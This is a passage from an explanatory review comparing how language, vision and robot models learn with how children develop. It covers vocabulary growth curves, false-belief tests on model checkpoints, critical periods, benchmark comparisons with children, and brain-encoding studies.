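Here D is the number of words, E is the loss that no amount of text would remove, and B and β are constants that Frank fitted to the results. With his estimate of β = 0.32, each doubling of the text removes about 20 percent of the loss that can still be removed. Going from 1 million words to 2 million gives a model the same proportional benefit as going from 12 million to 24 million. Frank calculated a similar measure for children and found that their proportional benefit rose as they got older.

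Even with the same formula, the measurements for children and models differ. A parent either ticks a word or doesn't, while a model's surprisal falls gradually. If a model counted as saying "duck" only when the probability it gave the word passed a fixed level, its curve might be much steeper. Scoring the models this way would show how much of the gap between their curves and the children's comes from the measure.

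Frank mentions other limits. Parents' reports reflect how readily a child talks as well as how many words she knows. His evidence comes from how well statistical models fit the data, not from an experiment that made children learn faster or slower. His language models were also small. Much larger ones can learn a new word from a few examples in a prompt, but generally only after training on far more words than any child hears.

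If the acceleration is real, it probably has several causes. Between the ages of one and three, children remember more and recognise words faster, so they can get more out of each sentence. They also get better at working out what new words mean. A child who knows "cup" and hears "whisk" while looking at a cup and a whisk can guess that "whisk" means the other object. Frank doubts that parents cause the acceleration by adjusting their speech, because parents don't usually match their speech closely to a child's level, and training language models on simpler text first hasn't helped them.

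### A network that keeps pace with children

Raviv and colleagues trained models on the speech in eight homes, and the models' vocabularies grew about as steeply as the children's, which seems to contradict Frank's result. Between 12 and 24 months, the partly projected curve fitted to Coral's vocabulary rises from 91 to 632 of the 649 listed words. Her odds of knowing a random listed word therefore rise about 230-fold, which corresponds to an exponent of 7.8. Her model stayed close to this curve.

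One possible reason is that the models received more speech each day as they "grew". If the daily hours rose steadily, a model had received about 1,350 hours of speech by 12 months and 4,200 by 24 months, a 3.1-fold increase instead of the twofold increase Frank assumes for children. But a learner with constant returns would raise its odds only 3.1-fold, far short of 230-fold. The longer hours also make little difference to Frank's conclusion. Measured against hours of speech on this schedule instead of months of age, his lowest estimate for children falls from 10.6 to about 6.5, still far above 1.

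Replay is another possible explanation for the steep growth. Repetition alone probably doesn't explain it, because Frank's models trained on the same text up to 20 times without their learning speeding up. But the way the repeated material is arranged could matter. Replay mixed recent days with older ones, while each pass in Frank's training covered the whole collection.

The settings fitted to each child, including the delayed start to word learning, are the most likely explanation for the timing. Coral's model also reached the halfway point sooner when the researchers made it update its weights more often, so they could shift the curve earlier without changing the speech.

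The scoring may have made the curve steeper. A word counted as learned after 15 correct predictions, and a cutoff like this, as with the fiftieth "duck", can make gradual improvement look sudden. Raviv and colleagues tried other scoring settings and still got curves close to Coral's. But under all of these settings a word was either known or unknown, whereas Frank measured surprisal.

An experiment could separate these explanations by using the same recordings and changing one thing at a time. Some models would get the same total amount of speech in equal daily portions, some would learn words at full speed from the start, and others would have just as many weight updates but no replay of earlier days. Researchers could also train a model on Coral's recordings with the settings fitted to a slower child. The settings would be producing the match if the model followed the slower child's curve,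 and the speech in Coral's home would be producing it if the model still followed hers. Researchers would need to score all these models, and Frank's, by both surprisal and the 15-prediction rule. Shah and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison because a match in one model shows at most that such a model can behave like a child, not which of its parts are necessary.

### Words, grammar and other people's beliefs

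Language models pick up word frequencies first, so they tend to learn common words earlier. Frequency matters less for children. Frank notes that it explains only a modest part of the order in which they learn words, and that a word's meaning, grammar and sound also affect how hard it is to learn. Toddlers leave "the" out of their first sentences, even though it is the most common word in English. Still, the order in which models learn words seems somewhat related to the order in which children do. Shah and colleagues cite work in which language models helped predict the ages at which children learn words.

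*Language acquisition* (Evanson, 2023) compared the order in which GPT-2 learned language skills with the speech of 54 children aged 18 months to 6 years. Children generally learn to distinguish the sounds of their language, then build up words, and then master increasingly complex sentences. GPT-2 also learned its skills in a consistent order, and it shared some but not all of its stages with the children. Even the skills it mastered last began to improve from the first steps of training, so the start of a "stage" depends on the threshold researchers choose.

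Researchers have since looked for abilities that depend less directly on grammar, such as recognising that someone holds a false belief. Suppose Anna leaves her keys in a drawer and goes out, and Tom moves them to a bowl. A child who understands false beliefs expects Anna to look in the drawer. Children typically pass the standard version of this test at about four, when they already speak in fairly complex sentences.

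Kouwenhoven and colleagues, in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026), tested 50 pretraining checkpoints from each size of OLMo 2, a family of models whose checkpoints are public. They found that the models became competent at syntax much earlier than at false-belief tests, according to *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026).

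Rivière and colleagues ran similar tests on OLMo 2 and an older family called Pythia. They used 192 short passages like the one about Anna's keys and compared the probabilities each model gave the two places as the next word. In half the passages, the character had seen the object move and so had a true belief. The last sentence either mentioned her belief ("Anna thinks the keys are in the") or only implied it ("Anna looks for the keys in the"). The Pythia models, which had trained on about a tenth as much text, stayed at chance whatever their size. The smallest OLMo 2 model didn't succeed either, despite its much longer training. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights improved, and only late in pretraining.

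The 13-billion-weight model answered questions about the situation itself, such as where an object was at the end of the story, more accurately than questions about false beliefs. It also generally learned to answer the questions about the situation first. One would expect this order if a model must track the scene before it can track what a character believes about it.

The model's success with beliefs was fragile. At the end of the main pretraining stage, it did better than chance on false beliefs when the last sentence contained "thinks", but worse than chance when it didn't. Late in pretraining, its accuracy also dropped suddenly on passages where the character had seen the move and the last sentence contained "thinks". It seems to have learned partly that "thinks" often introduces a mistake, as in "he thinks nobody noticed". When the researchers asked about the character who had moved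 the object and therefore knew where it was, the model's answers still depended on what the other character knew. Later training on examples and human preferences improved its answers about false beliefs when the text didn't say "thinks".

Children and these models therefore both learn syntax before they can follow false beliefs, but this shared order is weak evidence that they develop alike. A text model can learn about Anna only through sentences, so it needs some grammar before it can follow the story, whereas a child can watch Anna put the keys away before being able to describe it in a sentence. The models' dependence on the word "thinks" also suggests that they follow false beliefs partly by using a shortcut.

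### Late starters and forgotten languages

Frank's results suggest that toddlers get better at learning words, but people later get worse at learning languages. Someone who moves to a new country at five usually ends up speaking its language like a native, unlike most people who move at thirty. Adults who emigrate seldom forget their first language completely, but children can. One study found that Korean-born adults adopted by French families no longer recognised Korean, although some had lived in Korea until they were eight.

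Some researchers attribute this critical period to changes built into the maturing brain. Others think that learning itself makes any successful learner less able to change. Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, tested the second explanation on language models, which don't mature. They trained GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a model that fills in hidden words, on German or Finnish and then on English. Other models received both languages from the beginning, in alternating batches. The models went through 600 million tokens of each language six times.

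The models that started English late did at least as well as those trained on it from the beginning. Models trained on English first forgot almost all of it once training switched to German or Finnish, and kept it only if training on English continued. Going through each language 48 times instead of six didn't prevent the forgetting. A first language helped most if it resembled the second, but only on some of the measures. On a test of English grammar, models that began with the programming language Java did better than those that began with most human languages.

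The researchers then made the models less changeable after the first language. During training on the second, they minimised

L(θ) = L₂(θ) + λR(θ),

where L₂ is the loss on the second language and R is a penalty for moving the weights away from the values they had at the end of the first. R is larger for weights on which the first language depends more, as if each weight were tied to its old value by a spring and the important ones had stiffer springs. The number λ makes all the springs stiffer or looser. With stiff enough springs, the models kept their first language but learned the second badly, so both signs of a critical period appeared together.

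These experiments disprove the claim that any learner that learns a language well must become less flexible. They provide much weaker evidence that the human critical period is innate, because experience may make brains less flexible even if it doesn't do so to these networks. Constantinescu and colleagues suggest that earlier networks lost flexibility because they were extremely small, while theirs had spare capacity. Their models may also have stayed flexible because the researchers started the second language with a new optimizer, the part of the training program that sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. This may have allowed larger adjustments than the model was making at the end of the first language.

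### Getting worse before getting better

Children often say "went" correctly, then start saying "goed", and later return to "went", so their accuracy over time follows a U-shaped curve. The usual explanation is that they first memorise "went", then discover the rule of adding "-ed" and apply it too widely, and finally learn the exceptions.

In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025) reproduced this pattern in simulated robots. The study was published in *Science Advances*, according to the Korean newspaper Herald Business. Each robot resembled a small truck with a crane arm and learned to obey commands made of a verb, a colour and a shape, such as "push forward red pillar". The robots practised only 60 of the 180 possible commands. They earned reward for obeying commands, for varying their movements and for curiosity,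 by which the researchers meant taking actions whose results changed the robot's picture of the world.

After 60,000 rounds of training, curious robots obeyed 85 percent of the commands they had never practised, while robots without curiosity obeyed 41 percent. The robots without curiosity reached 81 percent when the researchers doubled their training, so curiosity saved time but wasn't essential. At first the robots obeyed only commands they had practised, and later they applied what they had learned to new ones. They took longer to learn to push objects left and right than to learn the other actions. Apart from this, they didn't clearly learn the simpler actions first.

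The researchers then introduced two exceptions by swapping "watch magenta pillar" with "be near green pole", so that each command had the other's usual meaning. In nine of ten robots, success on the exceptions rose, fell and then rose higher than before. Ten robots trained without the swap improved steadily on the same two commands. Tinker and colleagues also examined one robot's internal representations of the commands. Halfway through training, it represented "watch magenta pillar" much like the other "watch" commands, as if it were applying the general rule. By the end, its representation of this command was close to those of the "be near" commands. Final success on the exceptions ranged from 5 to 90 percent across the robots.

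The dip is better evidence of similarity to children than a curve that only rises, and the robot's internal changes fit the usual explanation of "goed". But networks very different from these robots also produce U-shaped curves. David Rumelhart and James McClelland obtained one decades ago with a network that learned English past tenses and had no body or curiosity. The deep linear network that predicted whether a salmon can fly also got worse before it got better, because it learned broad distinctions before fine ones. In all these systems, a general pattern temporarily overrides an exception, which can happen in many kinds of learner.

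Shah and colleagues argue more generally that similar behaviour doesn't by itself identify the process behind it. The robots' curves therefore can't show that curiosity has anything to do with children saying "goed". Tinker and colleagues tested what happens without the exceptions, but to learn whether curiosity contributes to the dip, they would also have to test what happens with the exceptions but without curiosity.

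## Infant and child tests given to trained models

Researchers need a model's checkpoints, the copies saved during training, to plot its learning curve, but developers rarely release them. Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026) write in *LEVANTE-bench* that they know of no prominent family of vision-language models (models that take in pictures as well as text) whose developers have released checkpoints. Researchers can still give a finished model the tests that psychologists give to infants and children. They turn each task into a picture or video with a question, then check whether models that pass the tasks children master late also pass the ones children master early.

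Testing a trained model can provide evidence against a humanlike order of development, but it can't confirm one. A model that passes both a task children master early and one they master late could have learned either first. If it passes only the late task, it evidently didn't need the early ability to acquire the late one, unless it once had the early ability and lost it.

### Twelve abilities and 230 models

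In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested 230 models, none newer than spring 2025. Their test, CoreCognition, has 1,503 questions covering 12 abilities, which they sorted by Piaget's stages. They left out the preoperational stage because they regard it as a transition. Many questions adapt classic experiments. In Piaget's three-mountain task, for example, a child looks at a model landscape and picks the picture that shows what a doll on the other side would see.

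Some models tend to choose the answer in a particular position, such as the first, whatever the question. The researchers therefore asked each question several times, rotating the order of the options, and averaged the results. Twenty people recruited online also answered the questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for people, for GPT-4o and for o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering and had the best average in the study.

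| Stage | Ability | People | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensorimotor | Boundary (where one object ends and another begins) | 86 | 87 | 79 |
| Sensorimotor | Continuity (a partly hidden object is still one object) | 79 | 63 | 64 |
| Sensorimotor | Permanence (hidden objects still exist) | 88 | 53 | 57 |
| Sensorimotor | Spatiality (where things are in relation to one another) | 76 | 68 | 61 |
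| Sensorimotor | Perceptual constancy (things don't shrink as they move away) | 91 | 81 | 88 |
| Concrete operational | Intuitive physics | 92 | 59 | 75 |
| Concrete operational | Perspective-taking (what someone else sees) | 92 | 43 | 55 |
| Concrete operational | Conservation (pouring water doesn't change its amount) | 89 | 70 | 78 |
| Concrete operational | Hierarchy (all roses are flowers, but not the reverse) | 72 | 58 | 75 |
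| Formal operational | Understanding intentions | 82 | 85 | 88 |
| Formal operational | Mechanical reasoning | 88 | 78 | 85 |
| Formal operational | Tool use | 92 | 97 | 98 |

On average, o1 scored about 14 points below people on the sensorimotor abilities, 15 below on the concrete operational ones and 3 above on the formal operational ones. So the models in this study were weakest at what children learn first. Luo and two colleagues, who all worked on CoreCognition, stated this result backwards in their summary, so the scores support their argument better than the summary does.

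Scores also vary widely among the early abilities. Both models came within about ten points of people on boundaries and perceptual constancy, but o1 fell 31 points short on permanence and 37 on perspective-taking. Seven of the 30 models with published scores seem to reverse the main result, scoring high on perspective-taking and very low on intentions. This may be a labelling mistake, because their scores look like the other models' if one swaps the perspective-taking column with intentions and the conservation column with hierarchy.

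Li and colleagues then plotted scores against model size. For seven of the nine earlier abilities, size helped less than it did for the later ones, and larger models did worse at perspective-taking. Li and colleagues conclude that making models bigger won't give them core knowledge. However, developers often attach the same image-reading network to language models of several sizes. The bigger versions have more capacity for language but the same capacity for reading images, so one wouldn't expect them to improve much at visual tasks.

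The researchers also found that models that scored high on permanence, spatiality or continuity didn't tend to score high on the late abilities. They take this as a sign that, unlike in people, the late abilities don't depend on the early ones. But one ability can depend on another even if their scores are only weakly correlated. Nearly all adults know that hidden objects still exist, so this knowledge can't predict which of them will do well in physics, even though physics depends on it. The finding is also in some tension with another from the same study, that scores on most of the early abilities predicted models' scores on most of 26 other benchmarks.

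### A bridge that really narrows

A model can also get the right answer by a shortcut. To detect this, Li and colleagues used a method they call Concept Hacking. They altered the pictures in 45 items to reverse the correct answer, and left the question and all irrelevant details unchanged.

One item shows a long bridge running out to sea, and the task is to judge whether the bridge really narrows or only looks narrower at its far end. It does not narrow in the original picture, but it does in an altered version with the same viewpoint and surroundings. A model that works out the bridge's shape from the picture gets both versions right. A model that treats all such narrowing as an effect of distance gets only the original right. A model that takes distant things to be physically thinner gets only the altered version right, and does so by accident. GPT-4o got the altered version wrong because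 its answer attributed the decreasing width to an illusion created by converging lines.

People did about equally well on the two versions, but almost no model did. Some models did well on the originals and worse than chance on the altered pictures, and others did the reverse. With 45 items, a model that gets 60 percent right has a margin of error of about 14 points, so a small gap between the two versions could be due to chance, but the large gaps are unlikely to be. Li and colleagues also write that larger models rely more on shortcuts, but they report no simple relation between a model's size and how easily the altered pictures misled it.

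GPT-4o's mistake doesn't prove that it lacks perceptual constancy. Adults make a similar mistake when they look through a peephole into an Ames room, a distorted room that looks rectangular from that spot. One friend looks like a giant and another like a dwarf. The adults have perceptual constancy, but they assume the room is rectangular, as rooms usually are. Still, the altered photographs contained enough clues for people to notice the change, but GPT-4o missed them and relied on its usual assumption.

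### What the early items require

Li and colleagues made their questions harder than the tests psychologists give to young children, on the grounds that the models know as much as educated adults. This makes failures on the early items difficult to interpret. In some of the permanence videos, someone hides a ball under one of several cups and then shuffles the cups. An infant in a violation-of-expectation test only has to look, but finding the ball after a shuffle requires following one moving cup among others like it, which many adults fail to do. A model that loses track of the cup will fail even if it represents the hidden ball as still being there.

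The classification of abilities as early or late is also questionable. Li and colleagues place understanding intentions and using tools in the formal operational stage, which begins at 11 or 12. Their example of understanding an intention is realising that someone reaching for a cup wants to drink. But toddlers eat with spoons, and research on core knowledge suggests that infants expect people to act towards goals. Luo and colleagues put understanding intentions at six or seven years at the earliest, while Li and colleagues say it matures at around 12.

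If intentions and tool use count as early abilities, mechanical reasoning is the only late one left, and the models score best on something toddlers can do. The results then suggest that models may do well on whatever text covers thoroughly, such as what tools are for and why people behave as they do, regardless of when children learn it.

A model's score also depends on the prompt. Of the prompts that Li and colleagues tried, a short description of the concept being tested helped most, raising accuracy by more than 6 percent. The models evidently had some knowledge that they didn't use without a hint. Tan and colleagues found much larger effects in a small model with 0.8 billion weights. Telling it to reason step by step raised its score in mathematics from 30 to 57 percent and lowered its score in vocabulary from 72 to 48 percent. A badly chosen prompt can therefore make researchers underrate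 a model, much as Piaget's methods may have made him underrate infants.

### The same questions for children and models

CoreCognition compares models with adults, so it can't show whether a child would do better than the models. Tan and colleagues compared the answers of 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany with those of 22 models given the same questions in six tasks. The models included GPT 5.3 and others much newer than those in CoreCognition.

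The models did fairly well in mathematics and at matching words and sentences to pictures. They did poorly at matrix reasoning, which means choosing the missing piece of a three-by-three pattern. In the mental rotation test, children had to tell a turned copy of a shape from its mirror image, and every model scored close to the 50 percent it would get by guessing. Tan and colleagues point out that specialised image networks can solve such problems, so the difficulty isn't common to all neural networks.

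The tasks that were hard for more capable models matched those that were hard for children more closely, though not as closely as the results from two halves of the children matched each other. The match was much weaker for the questions within a task. Children had difficulty with fractions and multiplication, whereas the models had most trouble counting the objects in a picture. Many of these models could multiply fractions but not count apples, which is true of almost no children.

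Wrong answers can reveal more than scores, because two learners may fail the same question for different reasons. Tan and colleagues measured how far a model's choices differed from children's by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ dᵢ log(dᵢ/mᵢ),

where dᵢ is the share of children who chose option i and mᵢ the share of the model's runs that did. Suppose 70 percent of children choose the right picture, 20 percent choose a particular wrong one, and 5 percent choose each of the other two. A model that is right 70 percent of the time and divides its errors equally has a divergence of 0.10 bits. Another model is also right 70 percent of the time, but makes most of its errors on a picture that few children choose, so that its shares are 70, 5, 5 and 20. Its divergence is 0.30 bits.

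In mathematics, sentence understanding and theory of mind (working out what characters believe and feel), the smallest models matched the errors of less able children, who were often younger, and larger models matched those of more able children. Size acted a little like age on these tasks. Vocabulary and matrix reasoning mostly showed no such pattern. Guessing may explain part of the match, since a five-year-old and a small model that are both guessing will spread their answers over the options similarly.

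*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests vision with 388 questions on tasks such as tracing tangled lines, finding a matching shape and counting stacked blocks. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1 percent, and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7 percent. Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the questions to children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12. Most models scored below the average three-year-old. Gemini scored above the three-year-olds but about 20 points below the six-year-olds.

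The test had 20 questions, so 20 percentage points is four questions, and there were only 20 children of each age, all from one school. The comparison also dates quickly, because the models were from 2025 and Gemini was already 15 points ahead of the next best. The kinds of mistakes are more informative than the ranking. In one puzzle, tangled lines lead from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. Gemini switched lines at a crossing and swapped the bins for the cup and the apple core. Chen and colleagues suggest that models compress a picture into something like a verbal description and lose the exact course of a line.

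This explanation may also apply to CoreCognition. A model that can't follow a line where it crosses another will probably have trouble following a cup as it is shuffled among others. Its low score on object permanence might then come from poor tracking, and better vision might be enough to raise it.

### Measuring surprise

Researchers can give violation-of-expectation tests to a video-prediction model without multiple-choice questions, by using the size of its prediction error in place of an infant's looking time. They show the model two nearly identical clips, one possible and one impossible, and it passes if its error is larger for the impossible one. A model that guessed would pass 50 percent of the time.

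In 2022, Luis Piloto and colleagues at DeepMind used this method to test whether a network needs a built-in notion of objects. Their system, PLATO, received each video already divided into objects, kept a separate description of each one and predicted how the descriptions would change. After training on as little as 28 hours of simple animations, it made larger prediction errors on impossible events of several kinds, such as one solid object passing through another, than on possible ones. Similar networks that did not divide the scene into objects did little better than chance. The result seemed to support the view that infants need some inherited grasp of objects before they can learn physics.

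Results from a later system suggest otherwise. In 2025, Quentin Garrido and colleagues, including Dupoux and LeCun, tested V-JEPA, a network from Meta that learns from ordinary videos with parts hidden, without being told what an object is. Its encoder turns stretches of video into lists of numbers, and its predictor uses the visible parts to predict the list for a hidden part. Most video predictors try to reproduce the hidden pixels, including every leaf on a tree, but V-JEPA's encoder can leave out unpredictable details.

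V-JEPA's prediction error was higher for the impossible clip than for the possible one in 98 percent of pairs from IntPhys, a set of computer-generated tests of concepts such as object permanence. It scored only 66 and 62 percent on two other sets, and did poorly on events involving gravity and collisions. Versions trained on just one week of unique video still scored above chance. Networks that predicted pixels scored closer to chance, as did multimodal language models, which had to answer in words.

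PLATO's result therefore applies to the networks Piloto and colleagues compared, not to every learner. Like Vong and colleagues' model of word learning, V-JEPA shows only what is possible. It shows that a network can learn to expect hidden objects to persist without a built-in representation of objects. A week of video is also more training than it sounds, because the network can go through it many times.

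In June 2025, researchers at Meta published IntPhys 2, a harder test with more varied and realistic scenes. People scored nearly perfectly, while most of the models tested scored at chance. High scores on the first IntPhys therefore depended partly on its simple scenes. These models had not learned expectations as general as those of babies, who expect the same things of a cat behind a sofa as of a box in a laboratory.

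### Tools, analogies and causes

If Gopnik is right that language models pass on knowledge without discovering much, they should do well when a familiar answer works and badly when it doesn't. Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik tested this by asking children aged three to seven, adults and several language models how to draw a circle without a compass. The choices included a ruler, which people associate with compasses, and a teapot, which has a round base to trace. Children chose objects that would work about 85 percent of the time, and adults about 95 percent. The models ranged from about 8 percent to 75 percent, with GPT-4 the best.

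When the researchers asked which object went best with the compass, the stronger models did about as well as people, so models fell behind mainly when the usual association led to the wrong answer. But GPT-4, which dates from 2023, was already close to the children. The later models in CoreCognition scored up to 99 percent on tool use, though those questions didn't necessarily require finding a new use for an object. So the experiment is better evidence of a weakness in early chatbots than of a permanent limit.

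Yiu, Gopnik and others then tested visual analogies in a study called KiVA. A child sees a toy before and after a change, such as a quarter turn, and has to pick the picture in which a different toy has changed in the same way. Even three-year-olds could solve some of these problems. Models could often identify what had changed, such as the toy's colour or orientation. They were worse at identifying how it had changed and at applying the change to a new toy, and they did worse on rotation and reflection than on colour. This agrees with the later results on mental rotation, although the two studies tested different children and models.

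A 2014 experiment on causes gave a less expected result. Christopher Lucas, Gopnik and colleagues used a box that lights up when certain blocks, called blickets, are placed on it. Suppose block D does nothing by itself, but the box lights up when D and F are on it together. If one blicket is enough to light the box, F is a blicket and D probably isn't. If the box needs two, both are blickets. After seeing evidence that the box needs two, four- and five-year-olds applied that rule to new blocks more readily than adults, who tended to go on assuming that one was enough.

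Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues gave language models versions of this task in 2025. The models easily found the rule when one object was enough but often missed it when the box needed two, even when the evidence was equally good. Their answers resembled the adults' more than the children's. The researchers suggest that models pick up the assumption that one object is enough from their text, nearly all of it written by adults. If so, a model can acquire this adult assumption without first being as open-minded as children are.

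## What happens inside networks and brains

In the blicket experiments, language models gave answers like adults', but they may have reached them quite differently, just as Ana and Bo got the same sums right, one by carrying and the other from memory. To learn whether similar behaviour comes from similar processing, researchers have to look inside. Some compare a network's internal activity with recordings from people's brains, which covers a great deal of activity but reveals few individual steps. Others trace a computation through the network step by step and ask whether people do the task the same way. Nobody can yet follow a person's thinking in such detail, so tracing reveals the steps only in the network.

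### Predicting a brain from a network

Suppose a woman listens to a story in a scanner that tracks blood flow in her brain, and a language model processes the same story. For each word, every layer of the model produces a list of numbers, its activations. Researchers pick a layer and a small region of the woman's brain, and predict the region's activity as a weighted sum of the activations:

ŷₜ = w₁x₁ₜ + w₂x₂ₜ + … + wₙxₙₜ.

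Here x₁ₜ to xₙₜ are the activations at time t and ŷₜ is the predicted activity. A program chooses the weights w that minimise

Σ(yₜ − ŷₜ)² + λΣwᵢ²,

where yₜ is the recorded activity. The λ term penalises large weights, because a program with thousands of activations to combine can otherwise fit random noise. The language model's own weights don't change. The researchers then predict the activity during a part of the story that they left out of the fitting, and score the prediction by its correlation with the recording. *Linguistics and Human Brain* (2026) calls this method encoding. It also describes the reverse, decoding, in which a program uses brain activity to work out what a person was hearing.

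Brain recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model would score well below 1 at predicting them. Researchers therefore estimate a ceiling, for example from how well one person's recording predicts another's, and report scores relative to it. These relative scores are easy to misread because the share of variation a prediction accounts for is the square of the correlation. If the ceiling is a correlation of 0.4 and a model reaches 0.2, it has reached half the ceiling but accounts for only a quarter of the predictable variation (4 percent out of 16).

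In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with several sets of recordings of brain activity. On one set, the best models came close to the highest score that noise in the recordings allows. Untrained networks with random weights also did fairly well. In 2024, Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues showed how such scores can mislead. Some researchers had fitted their predictions to randomly chosen moments and tested them on the moments in between. Because brain activity changes slowly, a predictor based only on closeness in time did better on these tests than the language models. Sentence length and word position explained most of the untrained networks' success.

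Better tests avoid these problems, but even on those, a high score shows only that the network's activations contain information that correlates with brain activity and that a weighted sum can extract. The brain may compute that information differently, just as a railway timetable can predict fairly well when a platform will be crowded without modelling how the crowd behaves.

Researchers can learn more by changing the network's input. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) describes a study in which researchers shuffled words, removed them or changed a sentence's meaning before giving it to a model. Changing the meaning reduced the model's match with brain activity most. Much of the match therefore seems to come from what the words are about, which two systems could represent similarly even if they handled grammar differently.

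Researchers can also ask which layers of a model match which kinds of information in the brain. *Deep LLM layers expose passage-level context in EEG during silent reading* (2026) used electrodes on the scalp to record people's brain activity as they read. Information about single words matched a model's early layers best, and information about the whole passage matched deeper ones, although rare words matched the middle layers. Brains and models may both build up from words to passages, but this likeness is fairly weak because any reader has to identify words before working out what a passage is about.

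### Brains at different ages

Nearly all of this research uses adult brains, so it compares end states. Comparing development requires recordings from children, which are hard to get. Kries (2025) notes that most studies of how young brains process speech have used scalp electrodes, which locate activity only roughly, and that few have examined more than the processing of sounds.

In *Emergence of Language in the Developing Brain*, Evanson, Bulteau and colleagues (2025) studied 46 people with epilepsy, aged 2 to 46. Surgeons had implanted more than 7,400 electrodes in their brains, about 160 per person, to find where their seizures began. The researchers played the participants an audiobook of *The Little Prince* and used encoding and decoding to find which features of speech their brain activity reflected, and where and when. Some features, such as individual speech sounds, came from linguistics,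 and others came from the activations of trained networks.

Even the youngest children's brains responded reliably to a broad range of features, and their auditory areas responded to speech sounds. The association areas, which combine information from different sources, responded to whole words only in older participants. According to The Decoder, these responses began earlier, lasted longer and grew stronger with age.

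The researchers then compared the recordings with wav2vec 2.0, a network that learns from audio, and the language model Llama 3.1. Training gave the networks representations that the researchers could find only in more mature brains. Evanson and colleagues conclude that the networks' training follows a path like the brain's development.

The evidence for a progression in the brains is more convincing than the evidence for a parallel in the networks. Kendiukhov says the comparison used model checkpoints, whereas The Decoder says the researchers examined the networks before and after training. A before-and-after comparison can show that training brings a network closer to an adult brain, but it can't show what the network learned first. An untrained network might appear to resemble a young brain only because it has little resemblance to any brain.

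The children's missing word-level responses may reflect less attention to the story or electrodes in the wrong place, as well as less mature processing. Two-year-olds understand many words, so their brains must process them somehow, even if the electrodes don't detect it. *The Little Prince* is a difficult book for a toddler, and doctors placed the electrodes where they suspected seizures. The researchers also compared people of different ages instead of following the same children as they grew.

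Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, provide better evidence about how networks develop. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* used checkpoints of OLMo 2 and Pythia to predict brain activity during language processing. As training went on, the models became better at predicting activity in the left side of the brain than in the right. This difference grew in step with the models' ability to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. It did not follow their progress in arithmetic or in matching brackets, and they acquired knowledge and reasoning later.

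In most people, the left side of the brain does most of the language processing. The McGovern Institute's *Language development in the brain* reports that this is already true by age four, although the language areas continue to change into adolescence. The finding suggests that what a model gains when it learns grammar resembles what the left side of the brain processes. It does not show that models and children become "left-sided" in the same way, because a child's brain changes as she grows, whereas here the brain recordings stayed the same and only the model changed.

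The order of development is more closely parallel in vision. The same researchers describe a study in which DINOv3, an image network, came to match the brain's early sensory areas first and needed more training data to match higher-level areas. The higher-level areas also generally mature later in children. Nobody has yet shown that language models come to match brain regions in a similar sequence.

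### Do networks converge?

If very different networks come to represent the world in the same way, perhaps people represent it that way too. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and three colleagues at MIT proposed that networks are converging in how they represent the world as they improve. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows of the things outside. Huh and colleagues treat pictures and texts as different shadows of one world, and argue that a network that becomes good enough at predicting either will form much the same model of that world.

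To test this, they needed to compare networks whose activations had nothing obvious in common. They took pictures with captions, gave the pictures to a vision network and the captions to a language model, and asked whether the two networks grouped the items alike. For each picture, they listed the k pictures with the most similar activations in the vision network. For its caption, they listed the k most similar captions in the language model. The score is the average of

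m = |A ∩ B| / k,

where A and B are the two lists and |A ∩ B| is the number of items on both. Suppose k is 10 and the item is a photograph of a lighthouse. If three of the lighthouse's ten neighbours are the same in both networks, m is 0.3.

Better language models matched vision networks more closely, even though they had learned from text alone. The highest scores were about 0.16, far above the 0.01 or so expected from two unrelated networks with a thousand items. Even at those scores, more than eight of an item's ten nearest neighbours differed on average. Huh and colleagues left open whether the mismatch was mostly noise or a sign of real differences.

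Fabian Gröger and colleagues argued in 2026 that part of the apparent convergence comes from how it is measured, because larger networks can get higher similarity scores even when they have nothing more in common. To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffled which items belonged together and measured how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones. Most of the convergence then disappeared on measures of the overall arrangement of items, but the networks still matched in which items were close neighbours. Shah and colleagues add that similarity scores also depend on choices such as which layer researchers use, and that no mathematical measure is guaranteed to capture what matters psychologically.

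A 2025 experiment by Rishi Jha and colleagues supports the idea that text models converge. They trained a program to translate one text model's activations into another's without showing it any matching pairs. The translation often worked well, which was possible only if the two models arranged texts in similar ways. But all the models had learned from human writing by broadly similar methods, so their similarities may reflect how people write as much as the world itself.

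The same doubt applies to pictures and captions. People photograph birthday cakes more often than drains, and they describe what they find interesting. A vision network and a language model could converge because people selected the data for both. Such convergence would still mean that machines end up more like us, but it would be weaker evidence that any intelligent system, including one trained without human data, would come to represent the world as we do.

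### Where vision networks group things differently

People's judgments provide a more direct test of whether networks organise the world as we do. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, published in *Nature* in 2025, Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues compared vision networks with people on odd-one-out questions. Each question shows three pictures and asks which one least belongs. A network has no opinion to give, so the researchers calculate one from the similarity of its activations. If s(a,b) is the similarity of pictures a and b, the probability of treating them as the pair, and c as the odd one out, is

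P = e^(s(a,b)) / (e^(s(a,b)) + e^(s(a,c)) + e^(s(b,c))).

A network might choose the odd one out of a green lizard, a cucumber and a dog by comparing how similar each pair is. If the similarity is 2 for the lizard and the cucumber, which share a colour and a rough texture, 1 for the lizard and the dog, and 0 for the cucumber and the dog, the network chooses the dog with a probability of 67 percent. Most people would choose the cucumber, because the other two are animals.

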